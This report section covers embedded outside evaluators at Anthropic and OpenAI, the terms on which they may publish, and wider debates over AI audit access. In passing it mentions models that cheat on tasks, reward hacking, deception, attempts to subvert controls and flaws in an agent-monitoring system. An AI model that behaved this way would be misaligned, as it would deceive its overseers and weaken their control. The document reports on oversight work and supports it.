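In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The two people said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on October 5. According to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have had company employees watch the evaluators as they worked, and another would have barred anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since a few specialist organizations work with several competing developers. METR (2026) explained in February that it sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive material to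 small groups of staff. Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026 and later probed its systems, according to METR's *Updates*. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

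These replies don't solve the hardest problem, which is that the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Details of how a company trained a model may explain why the model cheats on its tasks, but competitors would also want them. For example, the Hugging Face report is missing information about the unreleased model's training. An evaluator who is allowed to disclose a redaction can warn readers that something is missing, but they still can't check whether the missing facts support her conclusion.

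### METR at Anthropic

On October 14 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that any redactions or limits on access be disclosed. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

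Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on similar risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds architectural details because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it can share some of them after an internal review when the risk justifies it. The team is not allowed to share what it learns, even with METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

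METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the work of resident bank examiners, the model that ARC suggested to NTIA in 2023. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and no law requires it to let METR stay.

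METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less access but similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier will carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterward.

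### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI fired three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his description and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

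Both explanations could be true. An employee who gives an evaluator a document without permission has both communicated with an evaluator and broken a rule about sensitive information. To judge whether OpenAI's treatment was fair, outsiders would need to know what the three shared and how the company punishes similar breaches that don't involve evaluators.

The newsletter thezvi reports that all three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. It also quotes Balesni's account of his last week at OpenAI, when he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why the auditors had to bargain, since Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

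### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said that, depending on the evaluation, assessors would get some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's own researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the program to its commitments under the White House accord.

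Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest of the four assignments with a stated length. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models try to subvert the controls on them. They will look for this behavior in training, testing and internal use, and examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment of the quality of the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing what the developers wanted).

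METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models as OpenAI trains them.

The table compares these four arrangements with the three at Anthropic.

| Company and assessor | Subject and access | Contact with staff | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
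| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices, with access close to that of internal risk teams | Staff may share most information as they would with a colleague | No veto, and METR may publicly dispute redactions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic: Faculty | Model evaluations and adversarial testing, with less access than METR | Unclear | More limited rights than METR's |
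| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models subvert controls, with selected models, training data and records | Approved staff, and others only after Apollo informs OpenAI | Two reports, with redactions whose effect Apollo may explain |
| OpenAI: METR | One training run, within which METR sets its own priorities | Unclear | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information |
| OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests, with selected models and results | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | No public results about models that only OpenAI uses internally |
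| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Shares findings with OpenAI's researchers | Writes mainly for OpenAI, but will publish some findings |

METR depends least on the AI companies' money. In the six months before mid-August, it raised about $71 million in commitments. Few evaluators have that kind of support. Faculty belongs to a business consulting firm. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the offer down. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who signed the 2024 letter on a safe harbor, told CNBC that the problem was money "as always", because somebody has to pay for evaluators' work.

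### Which arrangements meet the conditions

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to what the letter's signatories wanted. METR controls its findings apart from narrow redactions, and its access is fairly called "employee-level" if the comparison is with internal risk teams. SecureBio's arrangement doesn't meet the condition on findings, because Anthropic can block it from publishing. Faculty's rights are also much more limited than METR's.

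At OpenAI, Apollo Research has the strongest stated rights to publish. OpenAI can remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Transluce has less control over what it publishes, because it can't tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work may be useful to the company, but it looks more like engineering help than independent evaluation.

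None of the four has broad access. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that this was "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed in October, which would have surveyed misbehavior much more widely. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a broader study of monitoring systems but have not settled its scope.

Retaliation is harder to judge from the terms of an agreement. Both companies promised under the EU's code not to retaliate, which may help an evaluator if one of them threatens to sue over a report. It would be much harder to show that a company had retaliated by not renewing a six-week pilot.

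### Whom the assessors may question

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticized the OpenAI program in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She thinks conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Messages can also help, since staff may mention a problem to one another long before anyone formally reports it.

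If an employee contacts Apollo Research without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with the employee. OpenAI therefore learns who came forward, which would make many people hesitate, especially after the October dismissals.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system failed for a week. Apollo can report the failure if it finds the gap in the system's records. If it can't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the failure, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps Apollo from publishing false rumors, but it lets OpenAI keep some true statements out of the report.

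OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about what they learn informally.

### Critics and supporters of the pilots

Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine. It pointed out that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and the employees they interview. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo Research because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property.

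The newsletter thezvi objected that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which an Illinois auditor will have to do from 2028. Their assignments also will not establish how common serious incidents are. California sued OpenAI the week of the announcement, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An assessor limited to one training run cannot test that claim.

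Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubted that even METR's access at Anthropic would be enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave something important unread. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both preferred it to no access, so they disagreed mainly about how much confidence it should give the public.

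The case for accepting limited pilots is good. No law forced OpenAI to admit anyone, and thezvi, despite its criticism, considered all four organizations good choices with valuable questions to study. A narrow study can also lead to repairs. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers found several new weaknesses, and OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its working safeguards, though they didn't verify the fixes.

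Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of that summer's work. OpenAI's staff accompanied the two researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Only a few months later, Apollo had the right to explain the effect of redactions, which is a clear improvement.

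Early pilots may therefore lead to better ones, provided people don't mistake four short assignments with restricted interviews for the access Altman promised. OpenAI has said it plans further embedded assessments, and Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with access to more models. The terms of those later agreements will show more clearly whether OpenAI intends to keep Altman's promise.

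### Researchers without an invitation

An embedded evaluator sees far more than a researcher with a safe harbor but needs the company's agreement, whereas a safe harbor protects anyone who follows its conditions.

The researcher who studies self-harm advice gains nothing from the seven arrangements, and OpenAI's usage policies still forbid her uninvited tests. The assessors are unlikely to do her study, because their work at OpenAI concerns deception, subversion and the company's safeguards against them, and a chatbot can give dangerous advice to a person in distress without deceiving its developer.

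Supporters of the 2024 letter had complained that only a fairly small group of researchers, chosen by the companies, had legal permission to test, according to 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI*. The embedded programs give a similar group far deeper access but don't change anyone else's. Yet a company takes a much smaller risk by letting strangers test its public chatbot for bias or bad advice without closing their accounts than by trusting six outsiders with its training data.

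## Why the groups agree on audit access, and where agreement stops

Fairness researchers, security researchers and safety organizations have often made the same requests separately. The 2024 open letter was a joint campaign, because its signatories agreed on one text. The comments to NTIA were mostly separate, and they resemble one another partly because NTIA asked everyone the same questions. In California, groups with different concerns backed the same bills but gave their own reasons.

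When people make the same request without coordinating, something in their circumstances probably leads them to it. A jointly signed text is weaker evidence of this, because a few organizers may have persuaded the others to sign. Four explanations for the overlap are plausible, and more than one may be true.

### Each group expects evidence for its own view

People who think discrimination is the worst problem with AI expect auditors to find discrimination, while people who fear that humans will lose control of AI expect auditors to find models that deceive their developers. Both groups can support audit access without first persuading each other.

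If the groups agree because each expects audits to reveal the harm it worries about, each should ask for the access that would reveal that harm. In comments to NTIA, the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted published audits that could help people bring lawsuits, while ARC wanted auditors to have as much access as a thief who had stolen the model. These requests fit the explanation, but the groups might have made them without expecting any particular result, because the two kinds of test need different materials. It would be better evidence if a group lost interest in access after a reassuring result. METR instead asked for broader access after concluding that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's critical threshold.

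The evidence may also settle less than either side hopes, because both could read the same audit and keep their priorities. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) examined the divide between researchers concerned with near-term and long-term risks from AI. They asked whether the failures of present systems can be treated as small-scale examples of the trouble that advanced AI will cause. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, for instance, may look to a safety researcher like an early sign of a model that escapes human control, while a fairness researcher may see a company selling a product that doesn't do what people ask of it.

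### Companies control the systems and the information

Companies also decide who may examine their systems, which is an obstacle for all three groups. If this shared obstacle explains why the groups agree, we would expect researchers to demand access mainly where a company can withhold it.

The cases support this explanation well. Researchers could test downloaded models, such as Meta's Llama 2, without the company's cooperation. The complaints instead concern chatbots that companies run on their own computers, data that platforms hold, and unreleased models. The requests also vary with the kind of control. People who test public products want protection from lawsuits and account bans, while people who study unreleased models want the company to give them access. This explanation is the strongest of the four because it also covers groups that never coordinated.

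Company control almost completely explains why campaigners want a safe harbor, but it only partly explains why they chose audits as the remedy. A researcher whom companies shut out could campaign for public resources instead. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* asked governments to give academics much more computing power so that they could replicate large systems and check companies' claims themselves. The researcher could also ask lawmakers to ban a product until its maker proves it safe.

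### Agreement on a procedure

Groups can request an audit together without agreeing on which harm matters most. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He explained that people in a legal dispute can agree on the result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, while disagreeing about fundamental principles. Two judges might both rule that the police needed a warrant to search a phone, one because she values privacy and the other because he distrusts the police. Sunstein wrote that when people can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

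Stix and Maas proposed using such agreements in AI policy. They thought the method suited cases where a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. They also believed experts influence policy more when they present a united front. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel between two scientists in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature, and its members missed a chance to promote responsible development together. By contrast, scientists who opposed antiballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those missiles.

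Stix and Maas named four areas in which the two sides might cooperate: norms for publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and protection from opaque systems that shape people's behavior. They did not list audits, but they suggested that both sides could study whether publicly naming faulty products leads companies to correct them, the question Raji and Buolamwini had investigated in *Actionable Auditing*.

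If the groups' positions overlap because they agree on procedure, supporters should back a specific arrangement for different reasons, and its text should not rank harms. The legal safe harbor proposed in 2024 closely fits this pattern. Its clauses set out what the company promises and how the researcher must behave, whether the research tests for bias or for a model's willingness to help with weapons. A signatory who cares only about bias gives up very little by protecting the other tests too.

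Mandatory audits fit less well. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguished agreement on abstract phrases, such as freedom of speech, from agreement on particular practices. "Independent audit" is closer to an abstract phrase, since people use "audit" for both New York's impact ratios and reviews of frontier developers. Stix and Maas warned about agreements this abstract. People can act on an agreement to certify products that pass specified safety tests, but if they agree only that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", they hide their disagreements and still have no policy.

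Sunstein's idea describes how people can agree, but it doesn't explain why these groups chose audits. They could also have backed whistleblower protection without agreeing on which harms matter most. Nor does the idea apply to most of the comments to NTIA, because the commenters had not agreed on anything with one another. The idea is more useful alongside company control, which gives the groups a common problem. A procedural request then lets them sign the same text.

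### People who work across the groups

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists 59 authors from 30 institutions. They worked at AI companies, universities and policy organizations, and several later took part in other campaigns. Miles Brundage and Elizabeth Barnes were both at OpenAI when the paper was written. Brundage later led the 2026 proposal for auditing frontier developers, and Barnes founded METR. Peter Henderson, then at Stanford, later co-wrote the paper behind the 2024 open letter. Rumman Chowdhury, who commented on a draft, ran Twitter's bias contest the following year.

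If people like these explain the agreement, their proposals should appear in more than one group, as the idea of bounties for bias did. J.B. Rubinovitz, one of the 59, wrote about it before the 2020 report recommended bounties for bias and safety together. Twitter and the Algorithmic Justice League both took up the subject soon afterward. This sequence suggests that people shared ideas, though it doesn't prove that Chowdhury got hers from the report.

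*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists 59 authors, but the list is weaker evidence of agreement than its length suggests because, according to a note on the first page, being listed doesn't imply endorsement of everything in the paper, except for the five lead authors. The lead authors came from OpenAI, two research centers at Cambridge, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They acknowledged that fewer than a third of the participants in the workshop that began the project were women, and that women of color were underrepresented, although many had relevant expertise. None of the three researchers who wrote *Who Audits the Auditors?* is among the 59 authors.

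Collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is also uncommon in academic work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If members of two equally large groups chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7%.

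The fields overlap more in subject than in co-authorship. Judging by keywords, 51% of authors with at least two papers had written on topics from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also left out policy reports and open letters, where collaboration may be more common, and did not treat security researchers as a separate group.

A few well-connected people can write an open letter and find signatories, so personal ties help explain the joint texts. Those ties explain the separate requests less well. For example, the professors who sued over the CFAA in 2016 were responding to the terms of service of housing and job websites, and nothing suggests that safety organizations gave them the idea.

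### Disputes over the subject and the auditor

People who agree that outsiders should examine AI systems still have to decide what the outsiders will measure. Every group faces a problem that *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* identifies, which is that narrow claims are easier to check than broad ones, but the public usually cares more about the broad ones. For example, an auditor can check a model's score on a particular safety test much more easily than whether the model is safe. Fairness researchers and safety organizations start with different broad concerns, so they choose different narrow tests.

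The choice also revives old complaints. Roytburg and Miller use "distraction argument" for fairness researchers' complaint that safety work neglects present harms. They also describe a "scoping argument" against ethics researchers, that engineers can't easily turn a demand for justice into a requirement for a model. Neither complaint matters much while researchers are asking for permission to run their own tests. But if they have to share one auditor, the time she spends on biological weapons leaves less for discrimination. Illinois has largely made this choice for its auditors, because its law is about catastrophic risk.

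The groups also disagree about who is qualified to audit AI systems. Security researchers usually accept a report from anyone who can demonstrate the flaw. Safety organizations often want specialists, especially for tests involving pathogens. Many fairness researchers want audits to include the people an AI system may harm, whatever their technical training.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends evaluating auditors and possibly accrediting them. It opens by quoting Meredith Whittaker, then the faculty director of the AI Now Institute, as saying that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* is more doubtful about licensing because AI methods and uses vary so widely, and suggests that licenses for individual specialties might work better. Specialty licenses are sensible because someone who can assess whether a model's weights could be stolen may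 know nothing about employment discrimination. But any license could exclude journalists like those at ProPublica.

### Dangerous tests and bad results

The three groups could probably agree to restrict tests involving pathogens, which most fairness researchers rarely need to run. They would find it harder to agree on who decides what else counts as dangerous. Security researchers are also used to publishing after a fixed wait, while safety organizations have good reason to keep a method secret as long as it still helps people build biological weapons.

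The groups disagree most about what should happen after a bad audit result. Security researchers usually want the company to fix the flaw. Safety organizations may want it to delay the model or restrict access. Fairness advocates may want compensation for the people harmed, or want the company to withdraw the system.

Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, two critics of research on algorithmic fairness, ask whether a system would be just if it did its task perfectly. If the police bought facial recognition software that was equally accurate for every group, it would pass a test like the one in *Gender Shades*, but a person who opposes mass surveillance would still want a ban.

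An audit law can leave open what happens after the audit, as New York City's does. This makes it easier for people with different aims to support the law, but it also means the audit may change nothing. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledges that even after somebody proves a company's claim false, the people it harms may lack the political power to force a correction.

### AI Now's case against relying on audits

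The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, made the strongest objection from the fairness side. Its report *2023 Landscape* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) argued, in a chapter on moving beyond audits, that audits can strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain.

The argument starts from the lack of an agreed standard of harm, which lets the company or its auditor limit an audit to the problems that least threaten the business. The consulting firm Deloitte, for example, had proposed using its own methods for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act because the rules didn't specify any. Large companies can treat such a procedure as a routine business expense, and they also supply many of the auditing tools. A good result makes a product look legitimate, while lawmakers and campaigners have less energy to pursue firm limits on what companies may do. Researchers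 and harmed communities, who have the least money, do much of the work of finding the harm.

The AI Now Institute contrasted broad audits with inspections by regulators looking for a specific violation. Australia's competition regulator, for instance, examined the algorithms of the travel website Trivago to find out whether the company had broken the law. The institute also considered technical audits alone less promising than making companies disclose how they organize and supervise their work on algorithms.

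Later events support part of this. Under Illinois's law, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported as a bill, auditors will judge developers partly against the developers' own safety frameworks. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let companies use certification as a defense in court. But industry groups opposed California's registry of auditors even though it requires nobody to undergo an audit, so they probably did not expect every rule about auditing to help them.

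Supporters of audits can also reply that firm rules depend on evidence. A ban on discriminatory hiring software has little effect unless somebody can show that a particular tool discriminates, and the Trivago case required an examination of the company's algorithms. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* said in 2020 that private audits should complement government regulation, not replace it. It also called for regulation to limit some uses of AI where companies can't yet ensure responsible development.

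That answers the objection in principle, but lawmakers have limited time and may stop once they have passed an audit law. To show that audits displace stronger rules, critics would need cases in which legislators gave up a ban or a strict limit and settled for an audit. The AI Now Institute's evidence is mainly about what the industry prefers. In several of the cases here, legislators gave up the audit itself. New York State removed an audit requirement from its RAISE Act, and California did the same with two bills.

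The institute still credits third-party audits by journalists and independent researchers with helping to start campaigns against harmful AI, and it supports a legal safe harbor from hacking charges for researchers who act in good faith. The groups therefore agree more widely on protecting uninvited testers than on audits.

### Can an evaluation show that a model is safe?

People concerned with severe risks have a different objection. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

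When a model completes a task, testers know that it can do at least that much, but a failure tells them only about the prompts, tools and time they gave it. Someone else might get the model to complete the same task next month with a better method.

Tests of ordinary behavior have an advantage over tests of dangerous capability because testers can sample ordinary questions at random. Suppose they put 300 randomly chosen user questions to a chatbot and get no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they can be fairly confident that the rate for such questions is below 1%. But they can't randomly sample methods that attackers haven't invented yet, so the same calculation can't show that a model is incapable of helping with a weapon.

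Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluations can't reliably forecast what future models will be able to do or robustly assess the risks from autonomous AI systems. They think these limits can't be overcome with the current approach to testing. A company that presents a clean test result as proof of safety therefore gives the public false assurance, even if the testers were independent and did their work well.

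They call evaluations valuable tools but say that people shouldn't rely on them as the main way to make AI safe. Evaluations can justify action even if they establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. If testers show that a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon, the company has reason to withhold the model without knowing what else it can do.

Deeper access can also make an audit that finds no problems more informative. A company's security and internal controls matter too, because a dangerous ability does less harm if nobody can misuse it. But if auditors fail to break a safeguard, that doesn't prove that nobody else could.

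The best remedy for false assurance is to report a clean result as limited, with the kind of disclosures about testing conditions that the AEF-1 standard already requires. Readers can weigh a claim like "We found no dangerous ability in four days." The company or a regulator then has to decide whether the model should be released without proof that it is safe.
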